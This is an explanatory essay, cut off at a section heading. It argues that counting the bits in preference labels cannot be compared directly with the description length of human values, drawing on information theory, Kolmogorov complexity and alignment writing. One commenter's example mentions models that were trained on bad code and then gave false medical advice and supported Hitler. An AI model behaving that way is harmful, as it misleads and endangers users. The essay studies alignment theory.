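# Bits in Training Labels and Bits in Learned Goals: Why They Cannot Be Compared Directly

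## The argument that feedback carries too few bits, and the two measures it compares

Developers train large language models first on large amounts of existing text and then on judgements of what the models do. A person, or sometimes another model, marks which of two answers is better or whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Each judgement on one input is called a label. In the best-known method of training on judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate model to predict which answer people would choose, then adjust the language model until its answers score well on those predictions.

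AI alignment is the study of how to make a system aim at what its developers intend. A system's goal is what it aims at after training, which one can represent as a function that ranks or scores outcomes. Some people expect feedback to fail at instilling the intended goal because labels carry few bits and human values take many bits to write down. They conclude that the labels cannot convey the values.

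The argument uses the word "bit" for two different quantities. In the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, bits measure a property of a probability distribution. In the algorithmic theory that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, they measure the length of the shortest program that produces a single object. The arithmetic subtracts the complexity of a goal, which is the second quantity, from the information in the labels, which is the first. The number of labels and the complexity of a goal are related only through the learner's prior beliefs.

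### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit.
2. So N comparisons carry at most N bits.
3. Human values take K bits to describe.
4. A learner cannot gain more information than its training gives it.
5. Therefore, if N is smaller than K, the comparisons cannot instil human values.

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 comparisons and K is ten million. Both numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured K. The labels would then fit in about 6 kilobytes, while the values would need 1.25 megabytes, 200 times as much. The calculation leaves out the model's size, its architecture and the text it was trained on beforehand, which is much of its appeal but also a reason to be suspicious of it.

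The five lines are a reconstruction from premises that circulate separately. The first, that a binary preference comparison conveys at most one bit, appears almost word for word in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents of unequal capacity communicate. A five-point rating could convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the paper assumes that noise in human ratings reduces this to between one and two. Practitioners count bits in the same way. The forum post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* estimates that a system in a well-known demonstration learned to do a backflip from around 900 bits of feedback.

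The usual source for the third premise is the thesis that values are complex. LessWrong's wiki entry *Complexity of value* defines it as the claim that "human values have high Kolmogorov complexity". Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 article, also titled *Complexity of value*, limits the claim to an AI that must do the right things without looking at humans any further, a condition that the crude argument drops. Everything such an AI needs to know about values has to be inside it when its builders finish, so its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. It does not follow that the data would have to arrive through labels.

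Other writers reach similar conclusions using quantities other than description length. Aran Nayebi (2026) calls encoding "all human values" inherently intractable, based on a lower bound on the communication that N agents need to reach approximate agreement on M objectives. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of expert demonstrations that suffice to learn a reward, and compares a reward built from 10 features with one built from 1,000. The number is about 200 times smaller for the simpler reward, and the post's figure for the complex one is 20 billion or more. But the formula gives only a sufficient number, so fewer demonstrations might also be enough. A reader of the post also pointed out that dimension differs from description length. A model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among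 its internal activations, but one still could not explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came closer to the argument in a 2022 talk on the big picture of alignment. He described the central challenge as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search space to the solutions compatible with them. His version is more careful than the five lines above. He treats a bit as whatever cuts the space in half, so the number needed depends on how large the space is and how much of it would be acceptable, and nobody has to transmit a complete description of anything. His bits can also come from any source, while the crude argument counts only labels. He accepts that values are algorithmically complex, but thinks fairly simple generators could produce them from data about the world. In that case, most of the complexity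 comes from the environment, and a developer need not supply it. A critic objected that a channel's capacity only limits what a receiver can learn and does not guarantee that it learns anything useful. Wentworth answered that the difficulty is more in getting bits that are really about human values than in getting enough bits.

### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

Shannon's measures all start from a probability. The surprisal of a label is log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability the learner gave that label before seeing it. Surprisal is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, about 0.015 bits at 99%, and about 10 bits at one in a thousand. So a single yes-or-no label can have a surprisal well above 1 bit if the learner was confidently wrong.

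Entropy is the average surprisal of a random variable under its own distribution:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because heads carries little information and tails, which carries more, is rare. The first premise rests on the fact that a variable with two values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, where entropy is the average information per outcome.

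Neither quantity concerns what a label is about. For that one needs mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, for someone who knows X. Take a learner that considers two goals equally likely. On a certain input the first goal favours answer A and the second favours answer B, and the labeller slips one time in ten. Before the label arrives, A and B are equally probable, so the label has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knew the goal would still be unsure whether the labeller had slipped, which accounts for 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are information about the goal. On an input where both goals favour A, the label still has 0.47 bits of entropy, all of it due to slips, and its mutual information with the goal is zero.

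### Description length, and its match with a prior

Kolmogorov complexity is defined without probabilities. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints x and then halts. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the example of a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones. About 55 bits are enough to write that number in binary and add the instruction to repeat a 1. The Shannon measure is an average over all strings of that length, and if each is equally likely, it equals 9,999,999,999,999,999 bits. Nearly all of those strings have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so their Kolmogorov complexity is about equal to their length.

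The definition extends to functions, so people can apply it to goals. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This definition has two limits as a measure. No program can compute K(x) for every x, and the value depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the values differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The constant becomes negligible as objects grow without limit, but it may not be small for a particular object, such as one person's values, because a language may or may not have the relevant concepts built in.

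A correspondence between codes and probabilities connects the two theories. In some codes, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a word ends. For example, four objects might have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If each object has the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length of its codeword, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to one. The Kraft inequality generalises this result. The weights sum to at most one for every code of this kind, and such a code exists for any list of lengths that meets this condition. One can therefore read a code as a probability distribution. One can also turn any distribution into a code that gives an object of probability p a codeword shorter than log₂(1/p) + 1 bits.

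A learner's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees any labels. By the correspondence, a prior weight of 2^(−L) matches a code of L bits. Describing a goal in ten million bits amounts to giving it a prior weight of 2^(−10,000,000), and a learner whose prior gives the same goal a weight of 1 in 1,024 has, in effect, a 10-bit code for it. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that the match is formal. One can use a code that corresponds to one distribution when the objects come from another, and the only consequence is that the messages are longer on average than necessary.

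### The same labels under different distributions

Two extreme cases show how much the two measures can differ. In the first, an annotator labels every comparison by flipping a fair coin, without reading it. After 50,000 comparisons, the labels have 50,000 bits of entropy, the maximum for that many binary labels, and their Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly close to 50,000 bits. By the count in premise 2, this is the best possible set of labels, but it has zero mutual information with any goal.

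In the second case the labeller applies a fixed goal to a fixed list of inputs and makes no mistakes. Anyone who knows both the goal and the inputs can predict every label with probability one, so for that person the whole set of labels has zero entropy. Now suppose a learner doesn't know the goal but gives equal probability to four candidates, and the list has two inputs, which the four goals would label AA, AB, BA and BB. For the learner, the pair of labels has 2 bits of entropy, all of it about the goal, and the learner will know which goal is right once it has seen both labels. The entropies differ because the labeller and the learner assign different probabilities to the same labels.

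Two labels would be enough to select one of the four goals even if each goal took ten million bits to write out. Grünwald and Vitányi make the general point early in their survey that a source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, yet both messages can be as complex as one likes. Such a learner already contained the four goals and must have acquired them somehow, as a defender of the crude argument could reply. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that the labels had to supply the whole description.

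The algorithmic measure behaves just as differently in the second case. Given the inputs, the shortest description of the labels is never much longer than the shortest program for the goal, because running that program on the inputs produces the labels. If the labeller prefers the shorter answer, one line of code reproduces all 50,000 labels, and another million would add almost nothing to the description. The first few dozen labels were still informative to a learner that began with no idea what the labeller wanted.

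### The theorem that links the two measures

The theories do meet in a theorem, and it is the most natural thing to cite in defence of the subtraction. Let f be a computable distribution, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy, and draw an object X from it. Then

0 ≤ Σ f(x) K(x) − H(X) ≤ K(f) + c

where K(f) is the complexity of the distribution itself and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. On average, the Kolmogorov complexity of what a source emits equals the entropy of the source, up to the cost of describing the source.

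The difference cannot be negative because shortest programs form a code of the kind described above, and no such code can have an average length below the entropy. For the upper limit, we can describe x by giving a program for f and then the codeword for x in the code matched to f. This takes about K(f) + log₂ 1/f(x) bits. The shortest description exceeds this by at most a constant, and averaging over x gives the right-hand side.

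The theorem relates the entropy of a source to the average complexity of objects drawn from that same source. The crude argument instead takes its entropy from the labels and its complexity from a goal, which is not an output of the labelling source. Applied to the labels, the theorem gives the average complexity of strings of labels, but it implies nothing about the complexity of whatever the labeller had in mind while producing them.

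If human values are one definite object, applying the theorem to the goal alone shows only that their complexity lies between zero and roughly itself. The source emits that object with probability one, so its entropy is zero however complex the values are. The theorem still holds because a distribution concentrated on one complex object is at least as complex as that object, which makes K(f) large enough to cover the whole difference between entropy and complexity.

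To get a usable number, one needs a probability distribution over goals that is simple to describe and spreads its weight over many candidates. If its entropy is ten million bits, a typical goal drawn from it has a complexity of around ten million bits. A learner whose prior is that distribution cannot single out the target from 50,000 binary labels, because their mutual information with the goal is at most 50,000 bits. This version of the argument is valid, but it replaces the complexity of human values in premise 3 with the entropy of the learner's prior.

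### A version that keeps to one measure

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes an argument of this valid kind. Of the arguments that come with a proof, it is the closest to the crude version. A designer has a true reward function over outcomes, which the agent does not know. The designer sends a message, such as a set of comparisons, and the agent uses it to construct a proxy reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy that maximises the proxy. The paper uses the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward to measure how much the proxy contains about the true reward. It then proves a form of premise 4 that nobody need dispute, which is that a message of fixed length must have at least that many bits.

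Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the mutual information that a safe proxy requires. "Safe" here means that the agent's expected true reward reaches a threshold V. This threshold is below what an uninformed policy earns (a robot with random weights, for example, falls over and does no harm) and above what a capable agent earns by maximising an unrelated reward. The limit is a product of two factors. The first is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with a small probability ε, which reflects the poor results of optimising an unrelated reward. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. This factor appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome,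 so the proxy has to rank a long list of fallbacks correctly. With V at 0.5, ε at 0.01 and p at one in a million (again invented values), the first factor is about 2.3 bits and the limit is about 2.3 million bits, far more than 50,000 comparisons can supply.

Everything here is a Shannon quantity, so the comparison is legitimate. But the theorem assumes a prior in which the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups, where rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups, and argue that the requirement would often remain prohibitive. Independence between groups is still a strong assumption for a system trained on a good deal of human writing about good and bad outcomes.

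Even this paper comes close to mixing the measures in an example. Its authors suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan would list millions or billions of outcomes. The terabytes are the length of an outcome written out in full. But by the paper's own derivation, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a million is safe, it takes about 20 bits, however long the full description is. The two figures agree only if safe outcomes are so rare that chance would almost never produce one. The authors may believe this about long trajectories, but it needs its own argument.

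### Which premises are in dispute

Premises 1 and 2 are true if "carries" refers to entropy. They set an upper limit on the bits in a label, and noise usually keeps real labels below it. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the loss of information as a cascade, in which people first compress their values into internal judgements and then express those judgements as feedback. Feedback richer than a binary choice raises the limit but doesn't change the argument.

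The dispute is over premises 3 and 4 and the step that joins them. Premise 3 assigns human values a single description length K, but description length depends on the language used and on what the reader already knows. Premise 4 is true of mutual information, but the four-goal example shows that it is false if "information" means the description length of the goal the learner ends up with. The conclusion follows only if both K measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about the goal and instilling human values requires the learner to identify one exact goal.

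## How long a goal's description is depends on what the learner already contains

Premise 3 treats K as a fixed property of human values. People who speak of "the" complexity of an object usually rely on a theorem that limits how much its complexity can depend on the language used to describe it. The theorem is correct, but it is too weak to support the argument.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

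A universal machine can imitate any other computer once it has a description of that computer. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print x. The invariance theorem states that for every machine T there is a constant b_T such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + b_T for every x

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the short proof. Take the shortest program for x on T and put a header in front of it that identifies T. U reads the header, imitates T, runs the program and prints x. Only the header adds length, and it depends on T alone. Applying this in both directions shows why the values for two general-purpose languages, such as LISP and Python, differ by at most a constant. (Some universal machines fall outside the theorem. If a machine accepts programs only as a row of tally marks, a ten-bit program may need a thousand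 marks, and no fixed header makes up the difference.)

The theorem is reassuring for very long strings, because a constant of ten million bits is only 0.001% of a trillion-bit string. Human values, however, are a single object of finite size, and if they take ten million bits in one language, the theorem permits another language in which they take almost none. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to build one by taking any general-purpose language and changing what one very short program does, so that it runs a long stored program that prints the chosen string. The new language can still express everything the old one could. The constant between the two languages is now about as large as the length of the stored program, which is the quantity people wanted to measure. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, calls the choice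 of machine "a fundamental problem" for this reason, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

One could fairly object that this language is contrived. Kolmogorov anticipated this objection in 1965, when he supposed that "reasonable" choices of language would give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands (quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 2008). This is not a theorem, but it seems plausible for languages that people design without human values in mind. If it holds, K is well enough defined for a reader that starts with nothing except such a language.

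A pretrained language model's weights hold a great deal of material drawn from text in which people describe what they want and argue about what is right. Many human goals can therefore be described more briefly to the model than to a bare Python interpreter. The trick language has the same advantage on a smaller scale, but it was designed to have it, whereas the model acquired it through training.

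### Describing a goal to a reader with background knowledge

The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. It can exceed K(x) by at most a constant, because the program need not use y. It can also be far smaller than K(x).

The chain rule relates the two. For a background b and a goal g,

K(b, g) = K(b) + K(g | b*) + O(1)

where b* is the shortest program for b and O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed constant. (Holding b* amounts to holding b and knowing its complexity, so it differs little from holding b.) It is easy to see that the left side cannot be much larger than the right. To describe both objects, write the shortest program for b and then a program that produces g from it. Each program marks its own end, so the pair needs no separator.

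The other direction needs a counting argument, which Bédard gives for a simpler version of complexity, up to a small logarithmic error. Suppose the pair has a description of m bits, and list every pair with a description at least that short. The list has fewer than 2^(m+1) entries. If b has about 2^l different partners in the list, someone who has b can specify g by its position among them, which takes about l bits. The list has room for only about 2^(m−l) strings with that many partners, so about m − l bits are enough to specify b. The two lengths add up to roughly m.

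Suppose a learner holds 1,048,576 (2^20) concepts, each in a form it can use, and one of them is the concept a developer wants. Describing that concept to a machine with no stored data takes 3 million bits, but the developer can pick it out for the learner with a 20-bit number and a short instruction that is the same for every concept. By the chain rule, the learner's collection must itself have a complexity of at least about 3 million bits, so the learner acquired that information before the developer sent anything.

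The example assumes that the collection contains the right concept. If its nearest entry differs from what the developer wants, the message must also describe the difference, which might take one sentence or a million bits. A large background doesn't guarantee a shorter message either, since a terabyte of weather readings would do little to shorten a description of kindness. We can't determine from the chain rule whether a language model's background is relevant enough, so we have to test that by experiment.

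### One direction for "goodness"

Commenters on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* disagreed about a case that resembles the 20-bit message. One argued that human values have few dimensions, citing experiments in which models trained to write bad code also began giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's activations often control this change. The commenter inferred that a very small part of the model underlies its understanding of morality.

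Another commenter replied with the comparison to elephants and aliens. The numbers that specify the direction work only because the rest of the model already contains an understanding of goodness for them to point to. They do not describe goodness themselves, so an alien without that understanding would learn nothing from them.

The first commenter conceded that the original claim had been "a bit glib" and offered a different estimate. The model's conception of goodness is presumably in the weights that the direction activates. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fits in 8 gigabytes and represents much else, so a decent approximation of goodness takes at most 8 gigabytes. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten factors would account for most of the variation in how people rank actions. Someone replied that each factor could still have a long description, though not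 an arbitrarily long one.

Conditional description length, which depends on what the reader already has, removes most of the disagreement. In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, writing out a direction at 16 bits per dimension takes 65,536 bits, so a reader that has the model needs a description of "goodness" at most that long. For a reader without the model, the upper limit is 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits. That limit is too loose to settle much, because it is 6,400 times the ten million bits in the invented example and the true length could be anywhere below it. Both limits apply to the model's concept of goodness, which may differ from the one its developers have in mind.

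### The complexity-of-value thesis

The complexity-of-value thesis, the usual source for premise 3, is about an AI that gets no further help from humans. Yudkowsky's article on LessWrong divides it into three claims. The properties people want consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates (intrinsic complexity). Attempts to reduce them to a short principle, such as Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure, fail (incompressibility). Small errors in the specification destroy most of the value (fragility), so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%.

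To support the first claim, the article cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, just distribution and adventure. Most of these do not reduce to one another. The article also gives the example of a hypothetical developer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After corrections, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. Each correction raises an issue that the earlier answers had not settled.

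Each new answer has a large description length conditional on the earlier answers, but that length also depends on what else the AI knows. Someone who had read a few novels would need fewer corrections than an AI that had read nothing, and we can't tell from the example how many questions would remain for someone who had read many more. The thesis can be true of an AI that has read nothing even if a well-read AI needs only a short message.

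The support for incompressibility is weaker. The article notes that most 1,000-byte strings have no short description, and that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. The real fraction is below 1 in 2^79, because the saving is 80 bits. But these fractions apply to strings drawn at random, and human values are not drawn at random. The first ten billion digits of π look patternless if you count digit frequencies, yet a one-line formula generates them. The article acknowledges that it has no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail. Its better evidence is that philosophers have made many such proposals and each has run into counterexamples.

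A proof could not establish that values take ten million bits either. By a theorem of Chaitin's, which Bédard derives, any consistent system of axioms is unable to prove that a particular string has complexity above a certain limit, which is roughly the complexity of the system itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases. Writing down a description of ten million bits would prove that ten million are enough, but a proof from ordinary axioms could not rule out a much shorter description.

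The article's figure of 1,000 bytes, which is only an illustration, equals 8,000 bits. If each comparison counts as one bit, a developer with 50,000 comparisons has more than six times that many, so by crude subtraction the labels would be sufficient. The article raises a different concern, that the examples may not include the distinctions that matter. That would leave perhaps 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, however many labels there are.

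### Values and the things that generate them

Wentworth's simple generators are the inborn mechanisms that turn a person's experience into values. If researchers worked out these generators, they could in principle give an AI data like the data people grow up with. The AI should then be able to reconstruct human values, differing from them no more than people from similar environments ordinarily differ from each other.

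His estimate of the generators' size starts from the genome, which limits what people can inherit genetically. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it fits in about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. The estimate becomes interesting only after one discards the genes that seem to have nothing to do with values, such as those humans share with plants. One listener summarised the result as a set of generators equivalent to tens or hundreds of components, each about as complicated as a rough face detector.

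Several listeners objected that much of what people value comes from culture. People in the Stone Age had nearly the same genes as people today but different values, and a human raised without culture might not even become generally intelligent. Wentworth found this plausible but thought it made little difference, because culture is part of the environment, and an AI with data typical of a particular culture should still arrive at that culture's typical values. This answers the objection as it applies to the size of the generators. It also means that the data have to include the culture, so a developer who chooses the data partly chooses the values.

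Another listener objected to the step that discards genes. The thyroid is not part of the brain, but thyroid disorders affect mood, and mood affects the values people express. People would probably value different things if their skin felt no pain, or if adolescence lasted two days instead of years. So "mere biology" may belong among the generators too. This objection weakens the estimate more, because it adds back some of the genes Wentworth removed. The total still cannot exceed 750 megabytes, but a limit that large is little evidence that the generators are simple.

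The useful relation for the bit-counting argument is K(values | environment) ≤ K(generators) + c. A learner that already has a rich record of human life needs only the generators to derive the values, if it can run them. It may not even need the generators, because people write down many of their values and an AI could learn those by reading. One listener remarked that developers don't want an AI to hold human preferences in the format of genes anyway.

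### Where a learned goal's complexity can come from

A defender of premise 4 might grant all this and still hold that whatever the system learns during feedback must come from the feedback. A basic inequality rules this out for description length. If a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, because one can describe the output by describing the input and the program. A training run is such a program. Let g be the goal the system ends up with, X the inputs, Y the labels, A the training code, W the initial weights and R the random seed. Then

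K(g) ≤ K(X) + K(Y) + K(A) + K(W) + K(R) + c

The crude argument keeps only the label term, K(Y). Suppose each of the 50,000 comparisons comes with 4,000 characters of text. At about one bit per character, roughly what good compression of English achieves, the inputs add 200 million bits. If the weights are those of the 8-gigabyte model, they could add as many as 64 billion bits. The labels add at most about 50,000 bits, but with the other terms included, a goal of ten million bits does not violate the inequality.

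The inequality only sets an upper bound on the goal's complexity, so it allows a complicated goal without implying that training produces one. A complicated goal could also easily be the wrong one, since a random seed can add complexity unrelated to anyone's values. The labels still limit the outcome, because N binary labels can lead training from one fixed starting point to at most 2^N different results.

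### Limits on computation

The description lengths so far put no limit on how long a program can run. For premise 3, this means that if the laws of physics and the early state of the universe have short descriptions, a short program could simulate the whole history of the universe, and a little more code could find the humans in it and read off their values. Picking out one planet among 10^24 takes only 80 bits. If physics involves real chance, the program might also have to specify which of many possible histories took place, which could take far more bits. The article on LessWrong raises a similar possibility, a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states that reruns evolution until it produces a species like humanity, but dismisses it as a practical method because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and destroy a hundred billion intelligent species.

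So K, in its strict sense, may be small. Yudkowsky's thesis is unaffected because it concerns specifications that real developers could find and use, but the crude argument has no such restriction. If K turned out to be 5,000 bits, the crude argument would imply that 50,000 comparisons were plenty. Nobody should believe that either, since no learner could carry out the simulation.

Conditional lengths have the same weakness. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so their conditional description length given the product is close to zero. Yet a computer without a fast method of factoring cannot recover them from a 600-digit product in a reasonable time. Similarly, a model's weights might determine the right concept without the model being able to use it. This is why the million-concept example required the concepts to be in usable form.

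Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for learners with limited computing. Choose a time limit T, and consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within that limit. Find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. For the best program, they call |P| the epiplexity of the data and the second term its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, namely the generator and its seed. For a learner limited to polynomial time, they prove that it has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

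Researchers cannot search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method measures the area under the loss curve above its final level, based on a heuristic argument that a long, sustained fall in loss means the network is absorbing structure. A slower and more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher and adds up the KL divergence between teacher and student at each step. The simpler method usually gives values several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

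One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. All the rules are about equally short. Networks were trained to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned everything there was to learn, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Data from rule 30 remained effectively random for the networks, with high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, the networks kept improving with more computation, and epiplexity was high.

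In a further experiment with rule 54, networks that had to predict the final state in one go learned more structure as their computing budget grew, probably by recognising recurring patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, networks that could work through the intermediate states became the better choice, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had found the short rule and were running it. This matters for the meaning of K because the learners with less computing needed the longer description. Human values might similarly come from a process that is short to describe but that no feasible learner can run, so a learner would have to learn a long practical description instead.

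The order of the data also mattered, even though total description length does not depend on order, by the chain rule. Networks trained on chess games learned more structure when the final board came before the moves than when it came after, and they were better at judging which side had the advantage in a position. Networks trained in either order did equally well on chess puzzles. Among the natural data, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small images had the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random to the networks.

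None of these datasets consisted of human preferences, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, not whether it is the structure one wants. Their definition does extend to a learner that already has a particular model. Applied to preference data and a pretrained language model, it would measure how much a learner with that background and a realistic amount of compute still has to learn, which is far more relevant to premise 3 than K is. They mention conditioning on a pretrained model as a possible use but do not pursue it.

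## What a label conveys to a particular learner

With background knowledge, a learner needs a shorter description of a goal, and the amount of information it gains from each label also changes. The same comparison can give one learner no information and another several bits. The crude argument does not account for this, because it treats every binary label as one bit regardless of the learner.

### Four quantities called "the bits in a label"

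The capacity of the answer format is log₂ of the number of answers a labeller may give. For a choice between two answers, it is 1 bit, regardless of which answer the labeller chooses or anyone expected. This is the easiest of the four quantities to count, and premise 1 is based on it.

The entropy of the labels depends on how often each label occurs. If annotators compare a new model with an old one and prefer the new model's answer 90% of the time, the labels have an entropy of about 0.47 bits each. Someone storing the labels could compress them to about that average size without looking at the inputs.

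The other two quantities are the label's surprisal and its mutual information with the target, given the earlier labels. Both depend on what the learner expected. Surprisal is calculated for the label the learner received, while mutual information is an average over the labels it might have received.

Four measures of the information in one label can give four different values. Suppose that in the dataset above, the old model's answer to one question is gibberish. Every goal the learner considers gives the new model's answer a 99% chance of winning, leaving 1% for mistakes, and the new answer does win. The format has a capacity of 1 bit, and the dataset has an entropy of 0.47 bits per label. The label's surprisal is 0.015 bits, and its mutual information with the target is zero because all the learner's candidate goals led to the same prediction.

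The table adds three cases from a dataset with equal numbers of each label.

| Label | Format capacity | Dataset entropy | Surprisal | Mutual information with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model's answer beats gibberish | 1 | 0.47 | 0.015 | 0 |
| A labeller who makes no mistakes answers the same question again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An annotator flips a coin, and the learner knows it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
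| A labeller who makes no mistakes answers a question that splits the learner's hypotheses evenly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four agree only in the last row, and the crude argument treats every label as if it belonged in that row. In the other rows the learner gains less than a bit. The coin flips are the extreme case. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) describes random labels as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task, since a network must store each label separately and none of them helps it predict the next.

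Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews how people teach programs to outline objects in images, and gives the formula for the last column. Let w(h) be the learner's current weight on hypothesis h, and let P(Y | h) be the distribution of labels that h predicts for the input in question. Then

I(Y; target) = H( Σ w(h) P(Y | h) ) − Σ w(h) H( P(Y | h) )

The first term is the entropy of the learner's overall prediction. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was right. If every hypothesis predicts 50/50, both terms equal 1 bit and the label conveys nothing. If every hypothesis predicts a definite label, the second term is zero and all of the learner's uncertainty about the label comes from uncertainty about the target.

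Researchers in active learning, where the learner picks the inputs it wants labelled, use this formula to choose those inputs. When they choose a batch, they can't just add up the bits for each label, because two labels may each convey 1 bit alone but only 1 bit together if one determines the other. The definition therefore has to include the condition "given the earlier labels".

### Bayesian accounting for labels without errors

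Suppose the labeller never makes a mistake and every hypothesis assigns one label to each input. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior weight P(h) on each hypothesis h. Each time a label arrives, the learner discards the hypotheses that disagree with it and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. The remaining hypotheses form the version space.

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) calls the total prior weight of the version space its "volume". The volume is 1 before any labels arrive and shrinks as labels rule out hypotheses. The learner's probability for the next label is the fraction of the current volume that agrees with it. If a label cuts the volume from 1/2 to 1/8, the learner had given it a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal was 2 bits.

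Multiplying these fractions gives the probability that the learner assigned to the whole sequence of labels, and the product is simply the final volume. Call it P(y). The target t agrees with every label, so Bayes' rule gives

P(t | y) = P(t) / P(y)

The target's posterior weight is its prior weight divided by the probability the learner gave to all the labels. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

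total surprisal = log₂ 1/P(t) − log₂ 1/P(t | y)

The first term on the right is the target's code length under the learner's prior, by the correspondence between codes and probabilities. The second is its remaining code length after the labels. A posterior weight can't exceed 1, so the second term can't be negative. The total surprisal is therefore at most the target's code length under the prior. The two are equal only when the target holds all the posterior weight, meaning the learner has identified it.

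This is the valid form of the subtraction that the crude argument attempts, because both quantities are measured in the same kind of bits. The labels must supply log₂ 1/P(t) bits, where P(t) is the learner's prior probability for the goal t. If a goal takes ten million bits to write down but the learner gives it a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, the labels have to supply only 10 bits.

The same accounting limits how often the learner goes wrong along the way. If it always guesses the label it considers more probable, it can err only when the true label had a probability of one half or less, and such a label has a surprisal of at least 1 bit. A learner that starts with a weight of 1/1,024 on the target therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, even over a million labels. Haussler and colleagues show that if the target really is a random draw from the learner's prior, the expected number of mistakes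 is at most half the expected total surprisal. (Predicting the error rate on new inputs from the number of labels already fitted is a separate matter, for which one needs an Occam bound.)

Bernstein and Yue (2021) apply the idea to a network's weights in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*. If there are N possible settings of the weights, all equally likely beforehand, and K of them fit the training labels, the information content of the version space (the set of those K settings) is log N − log K. Counting weights gives only log N, so a huge network may need few bits from its labels if a large share of its settings fit them.

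They also connect this quantity to description length. Suppose someone uses a pseudorandom generator to draw settings from the prior until one fits all the labels. Anyone with the same generator and seed can reconstruct that setting from the number of draws. With probability above 99.9%, this number takes at most 10 bits more than log₂(1/volume) to write down. So for someone who holds the prior, a typical setting that fits the labels has a description about as long as the total surprisal so far. That setting may not be the target, because the drawing stops at the first one that fits.

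### Three learners and sixteen parity functions

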